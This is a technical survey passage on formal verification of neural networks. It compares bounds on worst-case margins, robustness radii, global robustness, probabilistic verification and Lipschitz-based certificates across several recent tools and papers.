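Their example is a controller that plans a sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. The mode returns the lowest value it has found and the input that produced it. This is enough for the controller, which can use a good plan even if a slightly better one exists. But the value is an upper bound on f*, so a safety proof also needs the lower bound.

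### E-Globe

Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, designed a verifier around the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the minimum, f*. They argue that tight bounds on both sides give a "certified safety margin", whereas a relaxation alone does not establish how far its bound is from the true minimum. E-Globe looks for an interval of width ε that contains f*. They classify it as an incomplete verifier because it may stop before determining the sign of f*.

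Its upper bounds come from another exact description of a ReLU. Like the doubly non-negative relaxation, it splits the input t into a positive part p and a negative part q:

t = p − q, v = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and pq = 0

The last condition is called a complementarity constraint. If t = 3, then p = 3 and q = 0, so v = 3. If t = −3, then p = 0 and q = 3, so v = 0. The relaxation loosens these conditions, but E-Globe keeps them, so any solution describes a real run of the network. The value of f at that solution is therefore an upper bound on the minimum.

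Unlike the big-M encoding, this version has no whole-number unknowns, so a solver for smooth problems can work on it. E-Globe uses IPOPT, which moves through the interior of the permitted region towards a local minimum. For numerical stability, E-Globe relaxes the condition pq = 0 to pq ≤ 10⁻⁸ or a similarly small number. This lets a ReLU with an input of 0 have an output of 0.0001. Li, Kazi and colleagues report that the effect on the upper bound is below 0.00001. Running the network on the input the solver finds would remove this effect.

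The solver can still stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one. Li, Kazi and colleagues prove that, under a standard technical condition, the solution is the best one for its activation pattern if every undecided ReLU is clearly active or inactive, but another pattern could still give a lower value. This result doesn't apply to the one-input curve, because both local minima lie at creases, where one ReLU's input is exactly zero. A solver that starts near x = 3 could stop there, as the gradient search did. The case for these upper bounds is therefore mostly empirical.

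For lower bounds, E-Globe uses β-CROWN on parts of the problem with some ReLU states fixed. These bounds are much quicker to compute than upper bounds, so it solves for a new upper bound only occasionally. It starts each time from the previous solution, which made the solver two to five times faster in one test. To guide the splitting, E-Globe adds a bonus to the usual score for parts that match the activation pattern of the best input found, since the minimum is probably nearby.

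In any search for the minimum, L must be the smallest lower bound among the open parts, and a part can be ruled out only if its lower bound is above U. The algorithm as printed breaks both rules. It sets L to the largest of the old L and the two new parts' bounds. If we split the one-input curve at x = 3, the left part has a minimum of 1, so this update would make L at least 1 even though f(7) = −1. It also discards every part with a positive lower bound, which is fine for deciding the sign of the minimum but could discard the part that contains a positive minimum.

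### How close the bounds came

Li, Kazi and colleagues tested the upper bounds on ten images of handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The function f is the score of the correct class minus that of one other class. A mixed-integer solver computed the exact f*. The table shows the average distance between each method's bound and f* when each pixel could change by up to 0.01 or 0.1. CROWN-IBP is a version of CROWN that uses interval arithmetic to bound the values inside the network.

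| Method | Bound | Error at 0.01 | Error at 0.1 | Time at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | Lower | 2.57 | 68.01 | 0.0029 s |
| CROWN | Lower | 0.4719 | 42.73 | 0.0022 s |
| α-CROWN | Lower | 0.4673 | 35.53 | 0.1119 s |
| E-Globe | Upper | 0.0004 | 0.43 | 1.3624 s |

E-Globe's average relative error was 0.004% at the smaller change and 3.9% at the larger one. The mixed-integer solver took 161 seconds on average at 0.1. But the table compares upper bounds with lower bounds, which serve different purposes. The figures show that the difficulty lies mainly in the lower bound. At 0.1, the interval between α-CROWN's lower bound and E-Globe's upper bound is about 36 wide before any splitting, and nearly all of that width comes from the lower bound.

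A fairer comparison is with projected gradient descent, which also gives upper bounds. Li, Kazi and colleagues ran it and E-Globe on 100 cases from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. When pixels could change by up to 0.01, the average error was 0.17 for projected gradient descent and 0.0005 for E-Globe. At 0.03, the errors were 0.204 and 0.003.

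They also report that the attack produced a valid upper bound in only 21% of cases at 0.01 and 42% at 0.03, against 100% for E-Globe. These percentages are misleading because a run that found no counterexample was counted as a failure, even though every input the attack tried gives an upper bound. The attack also ran for only 0.002 seconds on average, so more steps and restarts might have narrowed the difference in error.

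On the same 100 cases, the mixed-integer solver's running time rose steeply with the number of undecided ReLUs. It was typically a hundred times slower than E-Globe's upper-bound solver when there were more than about 120, and many runs reached the 2,500-second limit, though it could be faster when there were few. It did more work, however, because it also had to prove that no lower value exists.

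The evidence for the complete method, with both bounds and splitting, comes from a single image. Li, Kazi and colleagues chose a difficult case on which the mixed-integer solver took more than 2,000 seconds. They ran E-Globe with seven tolerances from 0.01 to 1 and reported a speed-up of two to three orders of magnitude, which grew rapidly as ε increased. The upper bound was close to f* almost from the start, so most of the search went into raising the lower bound. On the same image, the pattern-based splitting rule raised the lower bound faster than the standard rule, most clearly after about 200 rounds.

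## The view that safety should be measured by distance or probability instead

Some researchers think the important questions for safety are how far an input has to move before the property fails and how often it will fail in use. They would measure that distance or probability instead of the minimum f*. Neither can be worked out from f* alone, even when f* is known to be exactly −1.

### The robustness radius

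Let m(r) be the minimum of f over the box of radius r around an input a where the property holds. The box contains every input whose numbers each differ from a's by at most r. m(r) equals f(a) when r is 0 and never rises as r grows, because a larger box contains all the smaller ones. The robustness radius is the value of r at which m(r) first reaches zero, so the property holds for every input in any smaller box.

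For the toy network with the property y > −5, f is 5 − |x₁ + x₂|. In a box around the origin, f is lowest at the corners (r, r) and (−r, −r), so

m(r) = 5 − 2r

and the robustness radius is 2.5. The square used so far is the box of radius 2, and m(2) = 1 is the margin found earlier. A yes-or-no verifier finds the sign of m at one chosen r, and an optimiser finds its value there.

One argument for the radius is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs. If we multiply the network's output and the threshold by ten, m(r) becomes 50 − 20r and the margin at r = 2 rises from 1 to 10, but the radius is still 2.5. The radius is also in the units of the input, such as steps of brightness or feet of distance, so an engineer can compare it with the known error of a sensor, or with the largest change an attacker could make to an image without anyone noticing. Strong and colleagues treat finding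 the radius as a second optimisation problem, and ask for the smallest change that would make a network mistake a person for a stop sign.

Because m never rises as the box grows, existing verifiers can find the radius by bisection. If the search stops early, the proof for the largest box verified so far still holds.

But the radius depends on the scale of the inputs and on how we measure distance. If the toy network's inputs are unrestricted, the counterexample nearest the origin is 2.5 away when distance means the largest change to either input, about 3.54 away in a straight line, and 5 away if we add the two changes together. If we count how many inputs change, the distance is only 1, because the counterexample (5, 0) changes just one input.

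The radius also doesn't measure how badly the property fails beyond it. Two networks that first fail at a distance of 2.5 have the same radius, even if one violates its limit only slightly and the other by a thousand units.

### Counting changed pixels

Changing a few well-chosen pixels can fool an image classifier, so the number of pixels changed is a natural measure of some attacks. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, prove that changing up to five pixels never alters the label. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the proof must cover about 2.4 trillion sets of five, with the pixels in each set taking any permitted value.

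The FocusBranch method starts with linear bound propagation, which gives a linear lower bound on the margin. To minimise this bound over all five-pixel changes, it calculates how much each pixel could lower the bound and subtracts the five largest amounts. If the result is positive, the image is robust.

If not, the method can split the problem into 784 cases, one for each pixel, with at most four changes elsewhere. The bound for a case is usually tighter, because the named pixel uses one of the five allowed changes and most pixels have little effect. The method splits unresolved cases again on a second pixel, and so on. Once a case has five named pixels, a mixed-integer solver settles it. FocusBranch can also name a larger group of pixels that must contain some of the changes, which covers many cases at once.

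At five pixels, Deng and colleagues verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, taking 75 seconds on average, while the best earlier tool verified 42.5%. On convolutional networks, they verified 85.9%, compared with 61.4% for the best earlier tool.

### From one input to every input

The main limitation of the radius is that it describes only one input. Even in the toy network, it is 2.5 around the origin but 0.5 around (2, 2). *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that network designers usually want to know about all the relevant inputs. Checking more inputs only partly solves this because, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) observe in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, proofs for any number of neighbourhoods imply nothing about the inputs outside them.

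No robustness radius above zero can hold around every input to a classifier. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two classes. Definitions of global robustness for classifiers therefore exempt inputs that the network classifies with low confidence.

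Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define the network's confidence as the gap between its highest score and the next highest. They fix a permitted change to the input, such as a small rotation, and look for the lowest confidence δ that guarantees safety, meaning that no permitted change alters the class of an input if the network's confidence is at least δ.

Suppose a network has one input x and chooses between two classes by the sign of x, with confidence |x|. If x can change by up to 0.1, an input with a confidence of 0.1 or less can reach the boundary, so δ is just above 0.1. Tripling the network's scores triples δ, so this bound, unlike the radius, depends on output scale. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen account for this by reporting δ as a percentage of the highest confidence the network can reach.

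The tool VHAGaR maximises the network's confidence over all inputs whose class a permitted change can alter, and δ lies just above that maximum. The tool encodes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, one for the original input and one for the changed input. This doubles the number of unknowns that must be 0 or 1, and the solving time can grow exponentially with that number.

VHAGaR reduces the work in two ways. If the permitted change blackens one pixel, every neuron that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies of the network, so the solver needs only one unknown for each pair. VHAGaR also runs a gradient search from many inputs at once, looking for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence but that the change can still move to another class. The highest confidence it finds gives the solver a lower bound on δ to start from. The solver then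 narrows the interval around δ, and the interval still contains δ if the solver stops early.

The tests covered image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons, and each problem had a three-hour limit. The table shows some results for a digit classifier with 550 neurons. The last column gives the highest confidence at which a search of 70,000 dataset images found a change of class.

| Permitted change | Lower bound on δ | Upper bound on δ | Found from dataset images |
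|---|---|---|---|
| Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| Black 9 × 9 square near the centre | 36% | 36% | 9% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23% | 44% | 12% |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 71% | 74% | 8% |

Across all tests, VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 9.2 times as high as those from dataset images. This is good evidence that ordinary data can make the worst case look much better than it is.

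It is less clear how useful the guarantees are. On the same scale, the classifier's highest confidence on any dataset image was about 30%. The guarantee for the corner square therefore covers many real images, but the other three cover none, because no real image reaches the confidence they require. The worst inputs may look like noise, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen include them because nobody has formally defined a meaningful image.

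They also compared VHAGaR with Marabou, using bisection. The average interval was 1.9 percentage points wide for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. The second figure exaggerates the difference because Marabou's upper bounds in the main results are all above 100%, a confidence no input can reach. Capping these uninformative bounds at 100% would make the intervals much narrower.

### Later work on pairs of inputs

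Athavale and colleagues had instead measured confidence as the probability that the network's final layer assigns to the chosen class. They too used two copies of the network and bisection to find the lowest safe confidence, but they tested only networks with up to 15 ReLUs. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) used a tool called TwoSafe on networks with up to 500 ReLUs and up to 561 inputs.

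TwoSafe tracks the two runs together. If an input ranges from 0 to 1 and may change by up to 0.1, the tool writes the two versions of it as

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

where each e can be anything from −1 to 1. Both versions can take any value from 0 to 1, but their difference is 0.05(e₂ − e₃), which never exceeds 0.1. The tool carries bounds on this difference through the network, because subtracting separate bounds on the two outputs would give a much looser result. When the bounds are too loose, it halves the range of one of the e's. Simply halving the range of x and x′ would miss pairs with one member on each side of the cut.

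The 2026 paper also relaxes the definition. In the 2024 version, a confident classification must not change, even to an uncertain one. The 2026 version counts a change of class as a failure only if the network is confident about both inputs. This makes sense if a person reviews the uncertain cases.

One test network recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings, each scaled to between −1 and 1. For changes of up to 0.01 and a confidence threshold of 90%, TwoSafe proved the relaxed property in 11 seconds but ran out of time on the stricter one. At a threshold of 60%, it found a counterexample to the relaxed property. On an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, proving the stricter property for changes of up to 0.001 took 182 seconds at a threshold of 99% and 6,742 seconds at 70%. These proofs covered only part of the network's input domain.

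A network that controls something has no classes to compare, so global robustness means that nearby inputs never produce outputs more than a set amount apart. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, look for the largest difference between the outputs of nearby inputs. In the toy network, changing each input by up to 0.1 changes y by at most 0.2. If the permitted difference is 0.3, the minimum of the permitted difference minus the actual one, over all pairs of nearby inputs, is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Checking robustness therefore again means finding the sign of a minimum.

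Their tool, SABRE, splits on the sign of the difference between a ReLU's inputs in the two runs. In either case, the difference between the outputs lies between zero and the difference between the inputs. A single relaxation covering both cases is much looser. When the inputs may differ by up to 1 either way, it allows the outputs to differ by 0.5 even if the inputs are equal.

Fukuda and colleagues report that SABRE solved more of 817 problems, and solved them faster, than methods that split on individual ReLUs. SABRE is still incomplete, because knowing the sign of a difference doesn't determine the state of either ReLU.

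### How often the property fails

Two networks can have the same minimum and fail at very different rates. The one-input curve from the first section has a minimum of −1 and is negative for x between 6.5 and 7.5, which is 10% of its domain. Compare it with

g(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(1 − 1000·|x − 7|), for x between 0 and 10

This function also has a minimum of −1 at x = 7, but it is negative only within 0.0005 of that point. If all inputs are equally likely, the first property fails for one input in ten and the second for one in 10,000.

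In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues made an early case for estimating the probability that an input drawn from a given distribution violates the property. The estimate is informative even when a network fails the property, and the method can handle larger networks than the formal verifiers of the time.

Simple random sampling is slow when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, we need about 30,000 samples without a failure. Webb and colleagues therefore adapted multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method keeps the samples with the lowest values of f, randomly changes copies of them, and keeps only the copies that stay below the current level. It then lowers the level and repeats. If a tenth of the samples pass each of six levels,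 the estimated probability is one in a million.

The method works best when f falls gradually towards the failures. The function g is 1 everywhere except within 0.001 of x = 7, so samples outside that interval don't show where to search. Any violation the method finds is real, but finding none is only statistical evidence that none exists.

### Proven bounds on a probability

Branch and bound can replace the estimate with a proof. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, split the input domain into boxes and use linear bound propagation to compute lower and upper bounds on f over each box. They add a box's probability to a "holds" total if the lower bound shows that the property holds throughout the box, or to a "fails" total if the upper bound shows that it fails throughout. They split the undecided boxes again, starting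 with the most probable.

On the one-input curve, five halvings are enough to prove that the property holds from 0 to 6.25 and from 7.5 to 10, and that it fails from 6.875 to 7.1875. If all inputs are equally likely, the failure probability is therefore between 3.1% and 12.5%. The true value is 10%, and further splitting narrows the interval around it.

The interval is certain at every stage, apart from rounding errors, which Boetius and colleagues leave to future work. They prove that the method eventually settles every question, provided that f equals zero with probability zero and the tested quantity isn't exactly at its threshold. Some other tools use less computation by giving bounds that hold only with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that are certain for high-risk uses, and they report that their method compares favourably even with one of these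 tools.

The method can also check properties that no single input can violate, such as fairness rules based on demographic parity, which compares how often a network approves people from two groups. A common rule requires the disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the other's. If the method proves that the disadvantaged group's rate is at least 42% and the other group's is at most 50%, then the first rate is at least 84% of the second and the rule holds.

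On fairness questions about very small networks that both tools could solve, the new method took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for an earlier tool, FairSquare. On a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, the new method averaged 21 seconds. Another tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes on more powerful hardware, according to its developers. Boetius and colleagues also made a harder set of eight fairness questions from income data and solved seven of them, each within an hour.

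These problems have at most eight inputs, far fewer than the 784 pixels of a digit image. Computing such a probability is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3SAT formula, whereas ordinary verification only has to determine whether one exists. The method also needs a distribution for which the probability of a box is easy to calculate.

### The case against relying on probability

Researchers who want worst-case answers object to relying on a distribution of inputs. The one-input curve fails for 10% of inputs if they are spread evenly from 0 to 10, never fails if they are spread evenly from 0 to 5, and almost always fails if they all fall between 6.5 and 7.5. The proof is only as relevant as the distribution someone chooses. When Boetius and colleagues analysed ACAS Xu, they treated all inputs in the domain as equally likely, which real encounters between aircraft probably aren't.

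An attacker doesn't draw inputs from any such distribution. Suppose an image has 3,072 numbers, each of which can change by up to 1 in either direction. Write the changes as x₁ to x₃₀₇₂ and let

f(x) = 1,536 − (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₃₀₇₂)

If the changes are random and independent, with every size equally likely, they mostly cancel out. A standard inequality puts the probability of a violation below 10⁻¹⁶⁶, so random testing would almost certainly never find one. But the gradient shows that raising every number lowers f, so an attacker can reach f = −1,536 in one step by raising them all by 1.

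The objection is weaker when nobody chooses the inputs. A camera with independent random noise in each pixel will almost never produce the pattern in this example, so a verifier that reports only the minimum would reject a network that is safe against that noise. The assumed distribution still has to describe the noise correctly. A fault that brightens every pixel together would produce the same pattern, which is very improbable under independent noise.

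## What the size of the minimum does and does not tell

A search for the minimum produces f* directly, whereas a distance or a probability takes a separate calculation. The minimum measures safety in one exact sense, but in most others its value depends on how someone wrote the property or scaled the network. The same limits apply to Bunel and colleagues' description of f* as a measure of how well a property holds, and to Li, Kazi and colleagues' statement that its distance from zero "enables quantitative robustness evaluation of neural networks".

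### What the margin guarantees

A positive f* is exactly the amount by which we could tighten the threshold before the property fails, and the size of a negative f* is the amount by which we would have to loosen it for the property to hold. The same is true of a property built with "and" and "or", provided we shift all its inequalities by the same amount, because subtracting m from every clause lowers f* by m.

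This concerns thresholds on the output. To learn anything about the inputs, we also need to know how fast f can change. A Lipschitz constant of f is a number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. Suppose x′ lies outside the domain, at a distance d from the nearest input x inside it. Then f(x′) is at least f(x) − Ld, which is at least f* − Ld, and this is positive whenever d is less than f*/L. The property therefore holds at every point closer than f*/L to the domain. For the same reason, the robustness radius around any input in the domain is at least f*/L.

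On the toy network, f is 5 − |x₁ + x₂|. If each input moves by at most d, their sum moves by at most 2d, so L = 2 when distance means the largest change to either input. With f* = 1, the square can grow by any amount under 0.5 on each side. No larger guarantee is possible, because at 0.5 the square's corner reaches (2.5, 2.5), where f is zero. In straight-line distance, L is √2, and the guaranteed distance of about 0.71 again equals the distance from the corner (2, 2) to the nearest point where f is zero.

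f*/L is usually only a lower limit on how far the input region can grow before the property fails. For example, the one-input curve raised by 3 has a minimum of 2 and a steepest slope of 2, so the formula guarantees that the interval from 0 to 10 can grow by 1 at each end. But the minimum is at x = 7, inside the interval, and the curve rises beyond both ends, so the property holds for every x.

The constant L must also be valid outside the domain. The function f(x) = 1 − 100·ReLU(x − 1) is flat between 0 and 1, so L = 0 is correct there. That value would suggest that the property holds everywhere, but it fails at x = 1.01.

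### What rescaling changes

Multiplying an inequality by ten multiplies f* by ten and proves nothing new. It also multiplies L by ten, so f*/L stays the same.

The scale of a classifier's last layer is just as arbitrary. Suppose an image gets the scores 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5, so the correct class leads by 0.8. If we multiply the last layer's weights and constants by ten, the scores become 20, 12 and −5 and the lead becomes 8, but the classifier picks the same class as before for every image. It also looks more confident, because softmax, the usual way to turn scores into probabilities, gives the correct class 65% before the change and 99.97% after it.

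A network with a larger margin is not necessarily safer. If one network has f* = 10 and L = 100, and another has f* = 1 and L = 2, the guaranteed distances f*/L are 0.1 and 0.5. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare the margins of an ordinary image classifier with those of one trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. They point out that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin at an image and still lose it within a far smaller distance. In their view, a large margin is evidence of robustness only if L is known to be small.

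When a property combines quantities in different units, the minimum can also fail to show that one of them is close to its limit. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the example of a robot whose position, on a scale from 0 to 10, must exceed 5 while its battery level, from 0 to 100, must exceed 30. At position 6 with a battery level of 80, the two clauses have the values 1 and 50, so their minimum is 1. The minimum is still 1 when the battery level has dropped to 31, almost at its limit.

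Let the position range from 6 to 10 and the battery level from 35 to 100. The minimum f* over this domain is 1, and the worst case is position 6. If we restate the position in centimetres instead of metres, the lowest values of the two clauses change from 1 and 5 to 100 and 5. The minimum f* is then 5, and the worst case is a battery level of 35. An engineer who uses the worst case to decide what to fix first would therefore choose differently depending on the unit, even though the robot is the same.

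Multiplying each clause by a positive number, even a different one for each, cannot change the sign of a minimum or a maximum. A verifier that decides only the sign can therefore ignore units, which is an advantage of treating verification as a yes-or-no question.

Even with the units fixed, two properties with the same meaning can have different margins. Every number satisfies both "y > −0.5 or y < 0.5" and "y > −100 or y < 100", but over outputs from −1 to 1 the first has a minimum of 0.5 and the second a minimum of 100.

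### Physical units and normalised clauses

The simplest remedy is to state each clause in a physical unit and compare only margins in the same unit. Venzke and colleagues did this in their power-grid study, and reported violations for generators and lines separately instead of taking one minimum over both. A violation of 500 megawatts means the same for any network that controls the same grid. Classifier scores have no physical unit, so this remedy doesn't work for them.

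Another option is to divide each clause's value by the range of the quantity it limits. For the robot at position 6 with a battery level of 80, this gives 1/10 = 0.1 for the position and 50/100 = 0.5 for the battery. The position still sets the minimum, but the battery level sets it once it falls below 40. Such normalisation is "essential in practice", according to the 2019 paper on the robot.

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example of why using one scale for the whole property doesn't work. A car must either keep its speed below 50 for a set time or take its engine above 2,700 revolutions per minute at some point. The value of the speed clause can be at most 50, and that of the engine clause at most 2,100. The speed clause has the value 45, which sets the value of the whole property. Dividing by 2,100 turns this into about 0.02,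 even though 45 is close to the speed clause's maximum.

The paper divides the value by the range of whichever clause set it, which gives 45/50 = 0.9. But the unscaled values still determine which clause that is. If the engine had also reached 2,800 revolutions, its clause would have a value of 100 and would set the value instead. The scaled result would then drop to about 0.05, even though the car would now meet both conditions. Normalising every clause before taking the minimum or maximum avoids this.

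Any such scale depends on the chosen range. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's percentage scale for confidence, for example, removes the effect of the last layer's scale. But no real image scored above about 30% in their digit classifier, so a margin that looks small on this scale may be large compared with those of real images.

### Dividing by a Lipschitz constant

Dividing a clause's value by its Lipschitz constant converts it to a distance in the input and cancels the scale of the output. Each clause can have its own constant. For example, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a check that uses a separate constant for each class that might score higher than the correct one.

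Suppose the correct class leads its two rivals by 0.8 and 2.5, and these leads have Lipschitz constants of 2 and 10. The guaranteed distances are 0.4 and 0.25, so the rival that is further behind limits the guarantee. Dividing the smaller lead by the larger constant would guarantee only 0.08. Separate constants work for any combination of "and" and "or", because dividing each function by its own constant gives it L = 1, and a minimum or maximum of functions with L = 1 also has L = 1. After this division, it makes no difference whether the robot's position is in metres or centimetres.

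Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard. The product of the individual layers' constants is an easy upper bound, but they call it "highly conservative". In the toy network, the first layer adds two inputs and the last adds two ReLU outputs, so each has a constant of 2 if we measure a change by its largest coordinate. A ReLU has a constant of 1, so the product is 4. This is twice the true value because it allows both ReLUs to change the output at once, although only one is ever active at a time. Using 4 instead of 2 reduces the guaranteed growth of the square from 0.5 to 0.25.

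For the one-input curve, whose ReLU terms have weights of 2, −3 and 4 and whose linear term is −x, the product is 10, but the steepest slope is 2. Such overestimates can multiply with depth. If each of ten layers unnecessarily doubled the bound, the final bound would be 1,024 times too large.

Estimating L from sampled slopes can instead give a value that is too low, because the sample may miss the steepest part. The best-known method of this type, CLEVER, extrapolates from the largest slopes in the sample. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, finds that CLEVER's estimates are often tight but are not formal certificates. If a sampling method put L for the toy network at 1.5, we would conclude that the square could safely grow by 0.66, but the enlarged square would contain counterexamples.

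Better upper bounds take more computation. LipSDP relaxes the problem to a semidefinite program, and LipMIP uses a mixed-integer program to solve it exactly for ReLU networks on bounded domains. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes both as giving much stronger guarantees than the quick methods but needing a lot of computation.

Xu and Sivaranjani split LipSDP's large problem into a sequence of small ones, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. They also compute the constant for a limited region of inputs instead of all inputs. In a small region, many ReLUs never change state, which removes much of the slack. If none changes state, f is linear there and L is the size of its gradient. In their experiments, the bounds approached that exact value as the region shrank.

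However, a tight local constant still has to cover the extra points outside the domain. Anyone who can compute f* on the domain can often compute it on a slightly larger one, which answers the question directly. The conversion is more attractive when obtaining L takes no extra computation.

This is true of networks built to have a known constant, the subject of Brau and colleagues' tutorial. A weight matrix that never lengthens an input has a constant of at most 1 in straight-line distance. If every layer meets this condition, so does the whole network. Some methods add a training penalty that pushes the weights towards the condition, but the weights then meet it only approximately. Others compute the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula whose result always meets the condition, or adjust each training step to keep the weights within the permitted set.

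The guaranteed distance around an image is then the lead of the winning class divided by √2, which can be computed with a single run of the network. The lead is divided by √2 because the winning score can fall while the runner-up rises. For such a network, the size of the margin has a meaning that scaling can't distort. But Brau and colleagues warn that without a training objective that rewards large margins, the guarantees are correct but close to zero.

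In the ideal case, the slope of f is exactly 1 almost everywhere, and f equals the distance to the nearest point where the decision changes. Brau and colleagues call such networks signed distance classifiers. The toy function divided by √2 already has this form, so its guaranteed distance was exact. Other networks are hard to bring close to this form. Attention layers, the central component of language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

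### Robustness in temporal logic

Researchers who test control systems faced the question of what a margin means before neural network verification became popular. They state requirements in temporal logic, which describes how a signal behaves over time. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives the example that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. The paper shows two signals that both satisfy this requirement, so a yes-or-no test gives the same result for both, even though a little noise would make one of them fail.

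They define the robustness degree of a signal as the largest disturbance it can tolerate, at any moment, before the requirement's truth value changes. The degree is positive when the requirement is true and negative when it is false. It can rarely be computed directly, so they approximate it. They assign each basic statement the signed distance from the signal's current value to the edge of the permitted set. "And" takes the lowest value and "or" the highest, while "always" takes the lowest over time and "eventually" the highest. One of their signals, sin t + sin 2t, peaks at about 1.76, so the requirement that it always stay between −2 and 2 has a value of about 0.24.

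The construction of f* is almost the same as Fainekos and Pappas's, with "for every input" in place of "always", but the two differ in how they score basic statements. For the inequality c·y > b, f* uses c·y − b, while Fainekos and Pappas's rule gives (c·y − b)/‖c‖, where ‖c‖ is the size of the list of weights. Dividing by ‖c‖ keeps the value the same if the inequality is multiplied by ten. If each output may be wrong by the same amount, their rule's value for y₀ > y₁ is half the difference between the scores. With a lead of 0.8, both scores could therefore be wrong by just under 0.4 without changing the order.

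This guarantee covers errors in the outputs. It doesn't remove the effect of scaling the last layer, and it doesn't give a distance in the inputs.

Fainekos and Pappas prove that their value never exceeds the true tolerance, but it can be lower. Take a signal that is always 0 and the requirement that it lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Each range alone tolerates a disturbance of 1, so the computed value is 1. Together the ranges cover −2 to 2, so the true tolerance is 2. If the requirement is "at least 0 or at most 0", the computed value is 0, although no disturbance could violate the requirement.

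When a requirement is true and uses only "and" and "always", the value is exact. Local robustness has this form, since the correct class must beat every other class on every permitted image. Half the margin is therefore exactly the error in each score that the requirement can tolerate.

Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, use the value of the constraint function, as neural network verifiers do. Their guarantee covers changes in the quantities computed from the measured signals, not in the signals themselves. If the value is r, the requirement keeps its truth value as long as every computed quantity changes by less than r.

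One of their constraints is x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 ≥ 0. If the left-hand side is 3, it can fall by 3 before the constraint reaches its limit. But it falls by 3 if x₁ and x₂ each fall by 1, so the constraint tolerates a disturbance of only 1 in each measured signal. This is the Lipschitz conversion again, with L = 3.

Donzé and Maler still make a good case for reporting the margin. The constants in models of physical or biological systems are often guesses, so a requirement that narrowly fails might hold after a small correction, while one that fails by a lot probably won't. It also helps to know which parameters to change, and in which direction, to make the model fit better.

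Donzé and Maler also explain what the number leaves out. Suppose a signal must be positive at some moment within a given window. One signal is positive for most of the window, another has a single short spike, and a third turns positive just before the deadline. All three get the same value because they reach the same height, but a slight delay would make the third one fail. They therefore define a separate measure of how far events can shift in time. Similarly, when a network steers a machine, a large margin in its output doesn't protect against the output arriving late.

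### Margins in training

Differentiable logics turn properties into numbers so that networks can be trained to satisfy them. These encodings resemble f, but many discard the margin. DL2, an early example, turns the inequality a ≤ b into max(a − b, 0), adds the values of clauses joined by "and", and multiplies the values of clauses joined by "or". A value of zero means the property holds. If a score must be at most 1,500, scores of 900 and 1,499 both give 0, while 1,510 gives 10.

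Even when a property fails, the size of a DL2 value is hard to interpret. Two clauses that each miss by 5 give the same total as one that misses by 10. Two alternatives that each miss by 0.1 give a value of 0.01, because "or" multiplies the two amounts.

Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) compared several of these logics using a proof assistant in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*. Fuzzy logics use values from 0 to 1, and DL2 in its original form uses values from 0 upwards. STL, which is adapted from signal temporal logic, uses all real numbers, with positive values for true statements and negative values for false ones. Of these, only STL sets no upper limit on the margin by which a statement can be true.

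The lost margin can hinder training. During training, a gradient search looks for the worst permitted change to each image, and the network then learns from the result. DL2 gives 0 wherever the property holds, so a search that starts at such an image has no slope to follow, even if a violation is close by.

In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026), Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained small image classifiers with different logics, including their new logic, QLL, then used Marabou to verify the properties around test images, allowing 30 seconds per question. The table gives the share of questions for which Marabou proved the property, averaged over five training runs.

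| Property | No logic | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: correct score stays above a fixed threshold | 2.0% | 24.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Digits: correct score stays the highest | 0.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Clothing: no confusion between garments and footwear | 19.0% | 31.0% | 25.8% | 87.2% |
| Dice: exactly one of each pair of opposite faces | 6.2% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 14.7% |

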